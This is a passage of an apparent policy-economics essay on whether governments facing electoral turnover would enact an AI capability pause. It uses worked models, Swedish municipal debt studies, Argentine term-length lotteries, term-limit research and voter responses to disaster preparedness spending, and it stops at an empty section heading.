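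Suppose a pause cost the full 0.6 percent of output in each year of a four-year term, or 2.4 percent of one year's output in total. Even the parties in the unmodified model would pause at once if they thought the total benefit was worth at least 13 percent of a year's output. Cutting the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point is worth that much if the catastrophe would cost 13 years of output, and human extinction would cost far more. On Furman's figures alone, a government that believed in the danger would therefore have no reason to postpone a pause.

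Furman's estimate leaves out the productivity gains that AI may bring, the loss of a lead over rival countries and the anger of the firms affected. On the other hand, a pause in capability research need not stop the construction of data centres, since customers and safety researchers would still use them. The model depends on how large the incumbent thinks the cost is relative to the benefit. A government that thinks the danger is unlikely could easily put c at 4 or 6, the values used below.

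### When defeated politicians also want to survive

The threshold of 5.5 assumes a party that places no value on anything that happens while its rival governs, which is hard to believe when survival is at stake. A more plausible party values the lower risk of catastrophe fully whoever is in office, but minds the cost of a pause only when it is in government itself. Harstad and Kessler treat pollution and public money in much the same way.

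For this party, the choices are worth:

- acting now: 10 − c
- having whoever governs next term act: 9 − 0.45c

At any cost up to 10, which is also the citizens' limit, the party would now rather act than see the pause never happen. In symbols, the "never act" threshold rises from [1 − δ(1 − p)]/(1 − δ) to 1/(1 − δ), so it no longer depends on the party's election prospects.

The "act at once" threshold does not change. Waiting a term still gives up a benefit of 1 and saves 0.55 of the cost, so a party that expects the next government to act prefers to wait if c is above 1/(1 − δp), or about 1.8. Caring about survival makes the party want the pause more, but gives it no extra reason to enact the pause itself instead of leaving it to the next government.

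Between 1.8 and 10, refusal is therefore a war of attrition. In the mixed equilibrium, a party that waits has an even chance of losing the election, and a rival that then acts spares it the cost c. This possible saving has to make up for the delay, which gives a probability of acting of

2(10 − c)/(9c).

| Cost c | Average delay in the unmodified model, in terms | Chance that a government acts if survival counts in full | Average delay if survival counts in full, in terms |
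|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.89 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.33 | 2 |
| 5 | 35 | 0.22 | 3.5 |
| 6 | never acts | 0.15 | 5.8 |
| 8 | never acts | 0.06 | 17 |

At a cost of 6, the pause is now possible, but with four-year terms it is delayed by 23 years on average. Toby Ord's median forecast is that transformative AI is only about 12 years away.

The change has a larger effect on why governments delay. In the unmodified model, a government facing a cost of 6 would refuse to act even if it knew that nobody else ever would. With the change, it would gain 4 by acting in that case, so it refuses only because it hopes someone else will act. If party A knows that party B dismisses the danger and would never pause, it no longer has that hope and should pause as soon as it is in office, provided that B would not undo the pause later.

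A catastrophe short of extinction might put the party between these two versions. If the party gives half weight to safety under its rival, the "never act" threshold is about 7.8, and the "act at once" threshold is still 1.8.

### When the danger may come before the next election

In the unmodified model, a tenth of the total benefit arrives in the term when the government acts. If AI is dangerous soon, more of the benefit arrives while the incumbent is certain to be in office. Let f be the share that arrives before the next election, and return to a party that places no value on what happens under its rival. Acting now is then worth

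10[f + ½(1 − f)] − c = 5 + 5f − c.

At c = 6, this is positive if f is above one fifth. So an incumbent that would otherwise refuse forever will act if more than a fifth of the benefit comes before the election and it expects nobody else to act. If f is a quarter, for example, acting is worth +0.25 to today's incumbent. If it waits, its successor may well refuse, because acting would be worth about −0.8 to the next government if a quarter of the remaining benefit again fell within one term.

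Once f is above a third, the incumbent acts even if it is sure that the next government would act. Waiting would save 0.55 × 6 = 3.3 but lose a benefit of 10f, which is larger. This higher threshold is the same for a party that counts survival in full.

Ord's forecast gives a rough estimate of f if we assume that the danger comes with transformative AI, that a pause would avert it, and that the chance of arrival is the same every year. A median of 12 years then implies about a 21 percent chance of arrival in the first four years. Because the party discounts later terms, those years account for about 29 percent of the benefit. An incumbent at the start of a four-year term would pause at a cost of 6 if it expected nobody else to. With two years left, as for a US president in late 2026, only about 15 percent of the benefit falls before the election, and the incumbent would refuse.

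The risk may not be so evenly spread. In Gan's 18-month scenario, which begins when an AI first automates software engineering, most of the danger comes at the end, as the monthly hazard rises from 0.0047 to 1.20. If the hazard stayed at 1.20 for a month, the chance of catastrophe in that month would be about 70 percent. Gan's formulas imply that about 11 percent of the total probability of catastrophe falls in the first nine months and 38 percent in the first fifteen. At c = 6, an incumbent with an election in month 9 would therefore refuse to pause, while one with an election in month 15 would pause without waiting for anyone.

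The electoral calendar could thus decide the matter, even though both governments understand the danger equally well. This assumes that both know which of the 18 months they are in. A government could easily miss the start of that period, or think it had begun when it had not.

### When waiting makes the pause more costly

Furusawa and Lai assume the cost stays fixed, but Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, explains why the political cost of restraining AI may grow. Policymakers do not yet know which rules are best, and they learn mostly by watching people use the technology. The industry has to grow for that learning to happen, and as it grows it becomes an interest group that can block the rules. Callander describes regulation as a race between the policymaker's learning and the industry's political power.

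According to Callander, that power depends on how many votes an industry and its supply chain have, where those votes are located under the electoral system, how sympathetic the public is, and how much money the industry has. He cites the cryptocurrency industry, which used the high market value of its largest firms to become the biggest political contributor in the 2024 US elections. Early entrants can also use their power against competitors by lobbying for standards that suit their own technical approach. Later entrants then have a reason to copy that approach, which may leave better ones unexplored.

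Callander's chapter offers an argument but no estimates, and it does not establish that the AI industry's power will keep rising. His own list suggests how it might not, since an industry could lose public sympathy even as it became richer.

Suppose that he is right and that a pause costs 4 now but 6 from next term on. For a party that places no value on what happens under its rival, acting now is worth 5.5 − 4 = 1.5. The party would prefer the next government to act, even at the higher cost, because that would be worth 4.5 − 2.7 = 1.8. But acting at a cost of 6 is worth −0.5 to whoever governs then, so the next government will refuse. An incumbent that foresees this acts now, but if it trusts its successor to act, it waits and the pause never happens.

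When the cost stayed constant at 4, the average delay in the mixed equilibrium was eight terms. This delay disappears when the cost is expected to rise, because the incumbent can no longer hope that somebody else will bear the cost.

If the cost instead rises more slowly, from 4 to 5 to 6, the government facing 5 will act, since it gains 0.5 and knows that its successor would refuse. The government facing 4 can count on this. Leaving the pause to the next term is worth 4.5 − 2.25 = 2.25 to it, and acting is worth only 1.5, so it waits. The pause therefore happens in the last term when a government is still willing to act. If a government misjudges which term that is and waits too long, the pause never happens.

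The effect of a rising cost is less certain when survival counts in full, because a government might still act once the cost reaches 6. If each party would then act with the probability in the table, acting now at a cost of 4 is worth 6 to today's incumbent and waiting is worth only 4, so it acts. If the incumbent is instead convinced that its rival would always act on taking office, waiting is worth about 8.2, so it waits.

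### When waiting makes the pause less useful

Delay can also reduce the benefit. Gan gives a simple rule for the value of a month's pause, measured in cumulative hazard saved:

value = mA − w.

Here m is the safety knowledge gained in the month, A is the hazard still ahead, and w is the hazard of keeping the current model in use for another month. The rule assumes that the pause doesn't change the path development takes afterwards. Early on, A is large and w is tiny. Later, A has shrunk because most of the danger that new knowledge could have reduced has passed, and w has grown because the model in use is dangerous.

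In Gan's scenario, the value of a month falls from 0.255 at the start to zero in month 16.7 if freed research compute goes to safety. If all compute goes to customers instead, learning is slower, and the value reaches zero in month 14.8. The table shows what happens if a year-long pause with safety research begins later. The 15 percent for an immediate pause is Gan's result, and the figures for later months are calculated with his formula.

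| Month in which a 12-month pause begins | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 0 | 15% |
| 6 | 19% |
| 12 | 31% |
| 15 | 50% |
| 17 | 81% |
| No pause | 75% |

The risk from delay rises slowly at first. A government that waited six months would have little reason to regret it, which may encourage it to wait longer. If an election fell in month 12 and the winner took office and paused in month 15, the probability of catastrophe would be more than three times as high as with a pause at the start. By month 17, a pause by the new government would increase the danger.

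These figures depend on the assumption that safety research is equally productive throughout and that its results stay useful. Stronger models may help researchers learn faster, and lessons from weak models may not apply to strong ones. Gan finds that neither change alone makes it worth waiting more than about two months. If both happen, with research becoming three times as productive by the end and half of early knowledge being lost, the best time to start the pause is month 9.2. But waiting until then lowers the probability of catastrophe only from about 30 to 27 percent. A government can cite this case to justify not pausing immediately, but not to justify waiting through a whole term.

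A joint pause with a rival country has a time limit too. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, compute keeps growing while both countries hold back, so the later a country secretly resumes research, the faster it can reach the frozen frontier. The trailing country's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 5.74 months two years later. As the time to respond shrinks, each country needs more monitoring, which eventually costs more than the pause is worth. In the worked example, this happens after 18.9 months. Verified safety research by both countries would extend the limit to 25.5 months. Halving the cost of monitoring, without that research, would extend it to 31.8 months.

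All these limits are shorter than a US presidential term. A president who began such a pause soon after taking office would probably still be in office when it ended, and could not leave most of its cost to a successor.

### Binding a successor, or getting in its way

So far, the parties have agreed about the danger, but an incumbent that takes it seriously may expect its successor to lift a pause. Suppose that a pause brings a benefit of 1 in each term it is in force, and that the rival party will repeal it on taking office. With even odds at every election, the benefits to the incumbent add up to 1 + 0.45 + 0.45² + …, or about 1.8. A lasting pause would be worth 10 to a party that counts survival in full. At a cost of 4, this incumbent would impose a lasting pause but not one that its rival will repeal.

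It would, however, give up as much as 8.2 more to make the pause hard to repeal. In Persson and Svensson's model, a stubborn conservative government has a similar reason to leave debt that restrains a high-spending successor. A cautious AI government could sign a treaty or require a supermajority to lift restrictions. It could also use as much of the pause as possible for safety research, because a successor would find the resulting knowledge harder to undo than a law.

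Callander suggests giving authority over AI to an independent agency, preferably a new one, which Congress would find hard to overrule. The industry might capture the agency, so the choice of its staff and powers matters. A determined new government can also get around settled procedures. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* argues that, when review criteria are stable, such a government can revise its actions until they pass and still shift power in ways the procedures should have prevented. That argument concerns public administration run by AI, but a government that wanted to evade a pause might use the same method on the pause's definitions and exemptions.

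Even an incumbent with a like-minded successor may want to make a pause easier for that successor. Suppose that chip monitoring and inspection would cost 3 now and reduce the later cost of a pause from 6 to 1.5. A party that places no value on what happens under its rival would refuse to pause immediately, because doing so would be worth −0.5 to it. Building the monitoring system and leaving the pause to the next government would be worth 4.5 − 0.7 − 3, or about +0.8. The next government would pause at once, because 1.5 is below the threshold of 1.8. Preparations for a pause could therefore be a sincere first step, though a government that only wanted to look concerned might begin them too.

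The AI Futures Project's Plan A has a schedule we would expect from the turnover model. *Agreements Have a Clock* describes a plan in which the United States and China would make a deal in 2029, pause at the level of top human experts in 2035 and restart in 2040. The pause would therefore start in the US presidential term after the one in which the deal was signed. At a cost of 6, signing is worth 1.8 to the government of 2029, but carrying out the pause is worth −0.5 to the government of 2035. The agreement would have to reduce the value of withdrawing by at least 0.5 for that later government. Another justification for the timing is that models in 2029 may not yet be dangerous enough to need a pause.

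A permissive incumbent that expects a cautious successor has the opposite interest. It could make a later pause harder by making public services depend on the newest models, signing long contracts for computing power or refusing to build any monitoring system. Spreading data centres across many constituencies would give the industry geographical reach, which Callander counts as a source of power.

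How far the cost would have to rise depends on the successor. If the next government ignores benefits that arrive under its rivals, raising the cost from 5 to 6 is enough to prevent a pause. If it gives survival full weight, the cost has to rise above 10 before it is certain to refuse. The permissive party must also care about a pause that its rival imposes. If it placed no value on what happened while it was in opposition, it would spend nothing to prevent one, unless the damage would last until it returned to office.

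Intentions would be hard to prove, because a government that encouraged AI only for the sake of growth would sign many of the same contracts and build the same data centres.

### Waiting in order to learn

A government with no political motive for delay might still wait because it does not know whether the danger is real. Suppose a pause costs 6 and has an 80 percent chance of bringing the full benefit of 10 and a 20 percent chance of bringing nothing. To patient citizens, acting now is worth 0.8 × 10 − 6 = 2. If they could learn the truth within a term and pause only if necessary, waiting would be worth 0.8 × 0.9 × (10 − 6), or about 2.9. They should therefore wait unless they are at least 94 percent sure that the danger is real.

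The answer changes if the danger is near enough that 30 percent of the benefit would come in the current term. Waiting is then worth only about 1.3, and citizens should act if they are more than about 71 percent sure.

Economists disagree about what learning implies, mainly because they disagree about how it happens. Callander summarizes two papers from 2024. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman's work supports caution when researchers can discover harms in a laboratory, without the industry growing. Regulators should then learn first and let the technology spread afterwards, which is an argument for a pause. In Joshua Gans's model, learning comes from use, so it can be best to let the industry grow despite the risks, and sometimes even to speed up its growth to learn sooner.

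AI probably offers both kinds of learning. Before releasing a model, laboratories can test whether it deceives its users, but they may not discover how millions of interacting systems behave until those systems are in use. Learning from use is also little help with an irreversible catastrophe, because the lesson would come too late. During a pause, researchers could partly measure Gan's central unknown, the productivity of safety research. In his scenario, a regulator that could rule out low productivity would sacrifice 4.1 percent of customers' five-year AI services, rather than 13 percent, to guarantee its limits on risk and delay.

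Callander and Hongyi Li consider firms that know more about the harms than the policymaker does. Because the firms hope to profit from AI, it is hard for the policymaker to learn the truth from them, and competition among them makes it harder.

Callander asks whether a government that has learned the truth will still be able to act on it. Suppose again that the chance of danger is 80 percent, and that the cost of a pause rises from 4 now to 6 next term. Even if everybody learns by then that the danger is real, a government that places no value on what happens under its rival will refuse to pause, because it values the benefit at only 5.5. Pausing now, before anyone knows, is worth 0.8 × 5.5 − 4 = +0.4 to the same kind of government. It should therefore pause while still uncertain, because by the time the danger is confirmed, no government will be willing to do so.

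A government that delays a pause in order to learn should behave differently from one that delays because of turnover. A government waiting to learn would fund tests, say what result would change its mind, and hold much the same view in opposition as in office. A turnover-driven party that gives full weight to survival would want its rival to pause at once, then find reasons to delay one when it took power. Such a reversal would still be weak evidence about any one party, since new information can arrive between elections and opposition parties demand many things they would not do in government.

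## Statistical studies of governments likely to lose office

One party's change of position after an election is weak evidence, but comparing many governments can show whether those at risk of losing office treat the future differently. Economists have mostly tested this with public debt, because nearly all governments borrow and publish the amounts. Their main difficulty is that nobody records how likely a government thought it was to lose.

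### Debt in Swedish municipalities

Pettersson Lidbom studied data on 277 Swedish municipalities from 1974 to 1994. All held simultaneous elections every three years, followed the same national rules and had the right to borrow, which made it possible to test two models of strategic debt against each other. In Alesina and Tabellini's model, any government that expects to lose borrows more. In Persson and Svensson's, a right-wing government that expects to lose borrows more, while a left-wing one borrows less.

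The simplest measure of a government's risk of defeat is whether it lost. This measure is crude because governments sometimes lose elections they expected to win, and such errors tend to make the estimated effect too small. Pettersson Lidbom therefore also predicted the risk from how often governments had lost in each municipality over the whole period. Power never changed hands in 117 municipalities and changed hands at least three times in 90.

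The table shows how much more debt per person, in Swedish kronor, a government certain to lose would leave than one certain to win.

| Measure of the risk of defeat | Right-wing government | Left-wing government |
|---|---|---|
| Actual election result | +577 | −1,375 |
| Prediction from the municipality's record | +1,654 | −1,279 |

Average debt was about 11,200 kronor per person, so the effects in the second row amount to 15 percent more debt under right-wing governments and 11 percent less under left-wing ones. This supports Persson and Svensson's model. It is also evidence against the idea that insecurity makes every party impatient, because insecure left-wing governments left their successors less debt.

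Real changes in a government's chance of losing are smaller than a move from certain victory to certain defeat. The estimate implies that a right-wing government would have about 4 percent more debt if its chance of losing rose from 25 to 50 percent.

The weak point is that the prediction compares different municipalities, and those where power often changes hands may differ from safe ones in other ways that affect debt. Pettersson Lidbom tested for lasting differences of this kind and found no sign of them, but could not control for them directly because the prediction relies on lasting differences between municipalities.

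A companion study avoided this problem by following the same municipalities over time. In election years, debt rose by 6 percent under right-wing governments that went on to win and by 12 percent under those that went on to lose. Under left-wing governments, it rose by 7.2 percent before a victory and by 1.5 percent before a defeat. Cause and effect are harder to separate here, because voters may have removed some right-wing governments for borrowing too much and some left-wing ones for spending too little.

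### Weaker results for national governments

Pettersson Lidbom knew of four earlier tests, which used American data or compared rich countries, and none found systematic evidence of strategic debt. One was an early version of Lambertini's *Are Budget Deficits Used Strategically?* (2003), which compares US budget balances from 1960 to 1995 with Gallup polls about the next presidential election. The chance of defeat had no consistent effect on the deficit. A weak result for Democratic presidents, in the direction Persson and Svensson predict, disappeared once Lambertini accounted for periods when the president's party did not control Congress.

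Annual data from sixteen rich countries showed the same result. Lambertini also found that conservative governments spent about as much as liberal ones on both defence and welfare, so even the disagreement over spending that Alesina and Tabellini's model depends on was hard to detect.

The American test could easily have missed a real effect. It covers few presidents, and every Republican among them faced a Democratic majority in at least one chamber of Congress, so none of the Republicans controlled the budget alone.

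Seiferling's *Fiscal Deficits and Executive Planning Horizons* found that governments more likely to lose office ran larger deficits, using data from 79 countries between 1980 and 2012. Seiferling estimated the chance of defeat from the governing party's lead and the size of past swings in the vote, which do not depend on how much the government has just borrowed. In the main results, a government certain to lose ran a deficit 0.75 to 0.86 percent of GDP larger than one certain to win. In a sample of 21 countries with more detailed election data, the estimate was 0.64 percent, but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The correlation between the detailed and rough measures of risk was only 0.28.

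The data fit another explanation about as well. When Seiferling allowed the effect to rise and then fall with the chance of defeat, one version of the estimates implied that deficits were largest when that chance was close to 50 percent, at about 0.7 percent of GDP above those of a safe government. The same estimates implied that a government certain to lose would run nearly the same deficit as a safe one. Governments that borrow most in close races are probably trying to win, which fits models of electoral pressure better than models of turnover.

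The Swedish pattern also appears in the larger sample. Right-wing governments ran deficits about 0.7 percent of GDP larger when their main opponent was on the left, and left-wing governments ran smaller ones when their main opponent was on the right. Seiferling's method forces these two effects to be the same size. The pattern does not appear in the 21-country sample.

Brender and Drazen (2007), in *Political Implications of Fiscal Performance in OECD Countries*, found that larger deficits in developed countries made leaders less likely to win re-election. A study that uses actual defeats to measure the risk of losing office may therefore attribute borrowing to that risk when the borrowing helped cause the defeat. Alesina and co-authors similarly found no evidence, across 19 rich countries, that voters systematically remove governments that cut deficits quickly. They considered the possibility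 that only popular governments attempt this, but still concluded that many governments can cut deficits and stay in office.

### When leaders default

Sovereign default is a single decision that hurts immediately and brings relief later, so it resembles an AI pause more closely than an annual deficit does. In Chatterjee and Eyigungor's model, insecure leaders postpone default because of this timing.

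A Federal Reserve study from 2012 matched 57 defaults by elected leaders in 36 countries to the leaders' terms of office. It divided each term into quarters and accounted for leaders who left early. In countries not already in default on other debts, first-term leaders defaulted in 8 percent of first quarters, 7 percent of second quarters, and 6 percent of third and fourth quarters. For re-elected leaders, the rate was between 8 and 10 percent throughout. The study found no robust pattern in the timing, and tentative evidence that leaders who defaulted were more likely to win re-election.

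This is a weak test of postponement. The stage of a term is a poor indicator of whether a leader expects to lose, since both popular and unpopular leaders reach the last quarter. Only 45 of the defaults were new, so the test could easily have missed a moderate tendency to delay.

### Lotteries for longer terms

When Argentina returned to democracy in 1983, voters elected all 254 members of the lower house at once. The constitution required elections for half the seats every two years, so half of the members had to serve two years and the rest four. A public draw in January 1984 decided who served which term. Because chance set the terms, differences in behaviour between the two groups are unlikely to reflect differences in popularity or ability.

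*Term Length and Political Performance* (Dal Bó and Rossi, 2008) compared the two groups during the two years when they served together. Members with four-year terms attended more committee meetings, and nearly twice as many of their bills became law. According to *Term Length and the Effort of Politicians in Argentina*, a summary of the published results by the research centre J-PAL, a longer term raised an index of effort by 0.21 standard deviations in the House. In the Senate, which drew lots for terms of two, four and six years in 2001, longer terms raised a similar index by 0.46 standard deviations.

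Dal Bó and Rossi explain this as investment: legislators work harder when they have more time to see results. A bill took 327 days on average to pass, so a member with a two-year term had about 13 months to introduce one and still expect it to pass before the term ended. Only a quarter of the members in the sample won re-election. Campaigning does not seem to be the cause, because the gap in effort did not widen in the second year, when members with short terms were seeking re-election. Six-year senators also worked harder than four-year senators before either group began campaigning.

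The lottery made less difference to members in safe seats, who could expect to stay in office whichever term they drew. This finding is the closest to the turnover models because it suggests that politicians respond to their chance of still being in office when their work produces benefits.

In the house, however, a single draw set the term lengths of two whole groups, so the experiment was closer to one coin toss than to 254 separate tosses. The measures also count attendance and bills, but don't assess the quality of the bills or any benefits they brought later.

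Titiunik (2015), in *Drawing Your Senator from a Jar*, studied similar lotteries in three US state senates, which hold them after redrawing electoral districts.

| Senate and session | Abstention rate, two-year term | Abstention rate, four-year term | Bills introduced, two-year term | Bills introduced, four-year term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, 1993 and 1995 | 4.5% | 2.4% | 50 | 51 |
| Texas, 2003 | 2.9% | 1.1% | 60 | 77 |
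| Arkansas, 2003 | 3.1% | 3.7% | 21 | 31 |
| Illinois, 2003–04 | 11.1% | 10.7% | 80 | 68 |

The differences in abstention in Texas and in bills in Arkansas are statistically significant. The difference in bills in Texas in 2003 is borderline, and the other differences could be due to chance. Texas allows an unusually good check because its senators did not draw lots in 1993 until late March, after the session had begun. The senators who drew two-year terms had abstained slightly less often than the others before the draw, but abstained much more often after it.

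Titiunik suggests that Illinois differs because its senators work nearly full time and have more staff. Short terms did not bring senators closer to their voters' views in any of the three states. But the senates have only 31 to 59 members, so the study could reliably detect only large effects. Titiunik also warns that lengthening every senator's term could have different effects from lengthening only some, because it could change how senators deal with each other.

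### Why term limits cut both ways

A term limit shortens a leader's horizon and removes the need to please voters. Furusawa and Lai's model includes only the first effect, and Bonfiglioli and Gancia's only the second.

*How Elections Matter* (List and Sturm, 2006) examines environmental policy in US states whose governors face term limits. Once governors could no longer run for re-election, their policies became less environmentally friendly in states with many committed environmentalists and much greener in states with few. A short horizon alone would have made governors in both kinds of state neglect the environment. The opposite changes suggest that governors had been courting votes and then began to follow their own views. Governors with overwhelming support, who needed those votes less, changed policy less.

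List and Sturm chose the environment because it decides the votes of only a small group. Their result would be a poorer guide to AI pauses if a pause became a leading election issue.

*Electoral Incentives and Firm Behavior* (2016) reports that US power plants spent less on reducing water pollution when the governor was a Democrat who could not run again, and that pollution increased. The plants probably spent less because they expected weaker enforcement. An AI pause would also depend on officials continuing to inspect companies after it was announced.

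Elections can restrain politicians as well as distort their choices. Brazilian mayors may serve at most two consecutive terms. In *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, Ferraz and Finan (2011) used government audits to show that mayors who could run again misappropriated 27 percent fewer resources than those who could not. A departing mayor has no voters to please and no future in office to protect, and these two effects of a term limit could each produce this result. Any such comparison also has to account for second-term mayors having had longer to learn how to steal.

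American governors behave in a similarly mixed way. Seiferling reports that Besley and Case found that governors who could not run again raised about $9 more per person in income tax and $7 to $8 more in sales tax, and spent about $15 more. They were more willing to impose a visible cost, but nothing suggests that they saved the money.

Results for legislators are less consistent. In Arkansas, where the lottery also affects how many terms a senator may serve in total, Titiunik and Feher (2018), in *Legislative behaviour absent re‐election incentives*, found that removing the chance of re-election had no detectable effect on five measures of output. *How Do Electoral Incentives Affect Legislator Behavior?* (2021) covers state legislators more widely, including some who have to step down but may run again later. Reaching the term limit changed behaviour much more among those who never ran again,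 and the contrast holds even for the same person at different times. This fits the idea that a chance of returning matters, although people who have already decided to quit may lose interest for other reasons.

A president's final term could therefore make a pause more likely than an earlier term would if the president wants one and voters do not, but less likely if voters want one and the president does not.

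### How likely an incumbent is to stay in office

The results of the turnover models depend heavily on p, the chance of holding office in a later term. The worked examples mostly use even odds, but actual frequencies vary widely. The last column below shows the present bias, β, that each frequency would produce if p were the same in every later term and a party gave half weight to what happens under its rival (α = 0.5).

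| Government | How often it stayed in power | β |
|---|---|---|
| Left-wing, Swedish municipalities | 87% of elections | 0.93 |
| Right-wing, Swedish municipalities | 76% of elections | 0.88 |
| National governments in Seiferling's 83-country sample | 49% of elections | 0.75 |
| US party that had held the presidency for eight years or more | 1 election in 8 | 0.56 |

The last row comes from *Incumbency Disadvantage of Political Parties* (Chatterjee and Eyigungor, 2019), which finds that parties lose votes after a long time in power, although individual officeholders benefit from incumbency. A party's share of the vote for the House of Representatives falls by 2.4 percentage points after it has held the presidency for six or more years. Candidates for governor do 2.2 points worse if their party has held the office that long and the sitting governor cannot run. A sitting governor who does run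 gains 6.7 points.

Chatterjee and Eyigungor's explanation is that policy changes slowly. After a long period in power, a party has moved policy close to what its supporters want, so they gain little from more of the same. The other party's supporters gain a lot from even a small change, so they are more likely to vote along party lines.

Eight elections are too few to estimate p precisely. One win in eight is compatible with a true chance anywhere from below 1 percent to just over 50 percent. The vote shares suggest a smaller disadvantage than that record does. If a party's vote typically varies by 4 points around an even split, losing 2.4 points cuts its chance of winning from 50 to about 27 percent.

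A party that loses after eight years also has a good chance of returning to office, which the constant p in the table does not reflect. Suppose two rival parties each win 70 percent of elections after a first term in the presidency and one in eight after two or more terms. A party in its first term then has a 70 percent chance of governing next term but only an 18 percent chance in the term after that. A party in its second term has a 13 percent chance of governing next term and a 28 percent chance in the term after that.

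With δ = 0.9 and α = 0.5, a pause that costs 6 and brings a benefit of 10 one term later is worth the following:

| Party in the presidency | Pause now | Pause next term | Pause in two terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| In its first term | +1.7 | +0.2 | +2.4 |
| In its second term | −0.9 | +2.1 | +3.3 |

The first-term party would rather pause now than next term, when it expects to be in office again and bear the cost. The second-term party refuses to pause now and wants its successor to do it. Both would most like a pause two terms from now. The rival would probably be in office then and bear the cost, and each party's own chance of governing would rise by the following term, when the benefit arrives (to 44 percent for the first-term party and 75 percent for the second-term party). If the chance of a third term is 27 percent instead of 12.5 percent, the second-term party still refuses to pause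 now, but only narrowly (−0.3).

If a party gives full weight to survival under its rival, pausing now is worth +3.0 in either term, so the party never rejects a pause outright. But leaving the pause to the next term is worth more than pausing now, by 0.5 in the first term and 2.1 in the second, so the party has more reason to wait as its time in office runs out.

The United States in 2026 fits neither row well. President Trump cannot run in 2028, so the Republicans will not have the advantage of running a sitting president. But they will have held the presidency for only four years in a row, so they may avoid the penalty for long service.

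### From debt and effort to rare catastrophes

Debt has to be repaid whoever is in office, and a government that borrows knows roughly how much its successor will have to pay. If a government doesn't act to prevent an AI catastrophe, the harm might never come, or it might come all at once. No study can follow hundreds of governments through such a catastrophe and compare those likely to lose office with those likely to stay.

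A party probably values human survival about equally whoever governs, but how much it values public money depends on who will spend it. Strategic borrowing is therefore better evidence that insecure incumbents will try to shift the economic losses from a pause onto their successors than that they will stop caring about the danger.

Even that effect seems moderate. Seiferling's highest estimate is that a government certain to lose shifts an extra 1.05 percent of GDP a year to its successors. Furman's estimates suggest that the United States would lose less than that, 0.6 percent of output, if the AI boom ended. Insecurity could therefore tip a close decision about a pause that cost 0.6 percent of output, but a government convinced that the danger was large would have far stronger reasons to act.

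The research on effort applies less well to AI pauses. An Argentine legislator who stays long enough to see a bill become law can claim credit for it, but a leader who stays in office after a successful pause may have no visible result to claim credit for. A longer term would encourage a pause mainly if the leader wanted to prevent the danger for its own sake or expected the danger to arrive before the term ended.

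Left-wing governments in Sweden that were likely to lose office cared about what their successors would do, so they did not simply push costs into the future. Their behaviour lends some support to the idea that a cautious government would hurry to restrict AI before losing office if it expected a permissive successor.

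## Whether voters reward prevention: election returns, surveys and AI polls

A government that wants to restrict AI before it loses office must also consider how voters would respond. No government has faced an election after imposing an AI pause. The closest evidence comes from natural disasters, where governments also choose between paying to prevent harm and paying to repair it later. Election returns suggest that voters do not reward prevention, although surveys suggest that they would.

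### Votes for relief, none for preparedness

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending with presidential votes in nearly all of the 3,141 US counties across the five elections from 1988 to 2004. For the three years before each election, they added up spending on relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, and on preparedness, such as flood control and hurricane planning.

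Counties differ in ways that affect both disasters and votes, so Healy and Malhotra used fixed effects to control for each county's usual support for incumbents and the national mood in each election. They could then test whether the president's party did better than usual in counties that received more money than usual.

Raising relief spending from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points in the county, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000. Preparedness spending won no extra votes, with an estimated effect slightly below zero. Even at the favourable end of the 95 percent range, the same increase in preparedness spending would gain only about 0.1 points.

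Government spending largely fit these results. Between 1985 and 2004 the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. Preparedness spending fell from 28 cents for every dollar of relief before the 1988 election to 5 cents before the 2004 election, or 1 cent without grants to fire departments that mostly concerned terrorism. Counties received 1.8 percent more relief for each extra percentage point of the vote they had given the president's party in the previous election, while preparedness spending was unrelated to past votes.

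This neglect was costly. Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on preparedness saved $7.37 of damage within a single election cycle. The total rises to about $15 when later cycles are counted, assuming an interest rate of 4 percent a year and a 6 percent annual loss of effectiveness. That total is rough, with a standard error that implies a range of about $3 to $27, though even $3 would be a good return. It is also an average over the projects the government chose, and the next project would probably save less.

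### Why the votes did not come

Healy and Malhotra considered five reasons why voters might reward relief but not preparedness, and tested four of them.

| Possible reason | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Relief goes to individuals, while preparedness is shared by everyone | Compare relief paid to individuals with relief for public works | Only payments to individuals won votes |
| Voters do not notice preparedness | See whether larger projects won votes | They did not |
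| Voters cannot tell which president deserves credit | Look only at projects begun and finished within one presidential term | These won no votes either |
| Voters care only about the short term | Look only at spending in the year before the election | Results were much the same as over three years |
| Voters cannot know how bad the damage would otherwise have been | None | |

Healy and Malhotra conclude that payments to individuals explain part of the pattern and that most of the other reasons do not fit the evidence. Some of these tests are weaker than they appear. A president may finish a levee within one term, but the flood it holds back may come ten years later. Project size is also a poor guide to whether voters heard about a project, and Healy and Malhotra had no data on news coverage. They also could not tell whether voters would reward preparedness spending that benefited them personally,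 because only 0.4 percent of preparedness money went to individuals.

The result on timing counts against models in which voters forget. In Nordhaus's model, relief in the year before an election should win far more votes than relief two years earlier, but it did not. Healy and Malhotra still call voters myopic, by which they mean that voters are unwilling to spend before a disaster has happened. That differs from having a low discount factor, and they infer it from votes rather than measuring what voters want.

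A few cases suggest that voters respond to prevention when they can see it. In the late 1990s the Federal Emergency Management Agency's Project Impact programme gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and brought local businesses and leaders into the planning. The Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9 points better in those counties between 1996 and 2000 than in others. But the agency chose the communities, so they may have differed from others in ways that also affected the vote.

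Hurricane Katrina made flooding vivid even to people far from New Orleans. In 2006, Californians approved $4.1 billion of borrowing for flood control with 64 percent of the vote. In Los Angeles County, where little of the work would take place, 67 percent voted in favour. But concern can fade quickly. In late 2006, 30 percent of New Orleans residents put repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 percent of the city's voters named flood protection as their top concern. (The questions differed, so the true fall was probably smaller.)

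### What voters say when somebody asks them

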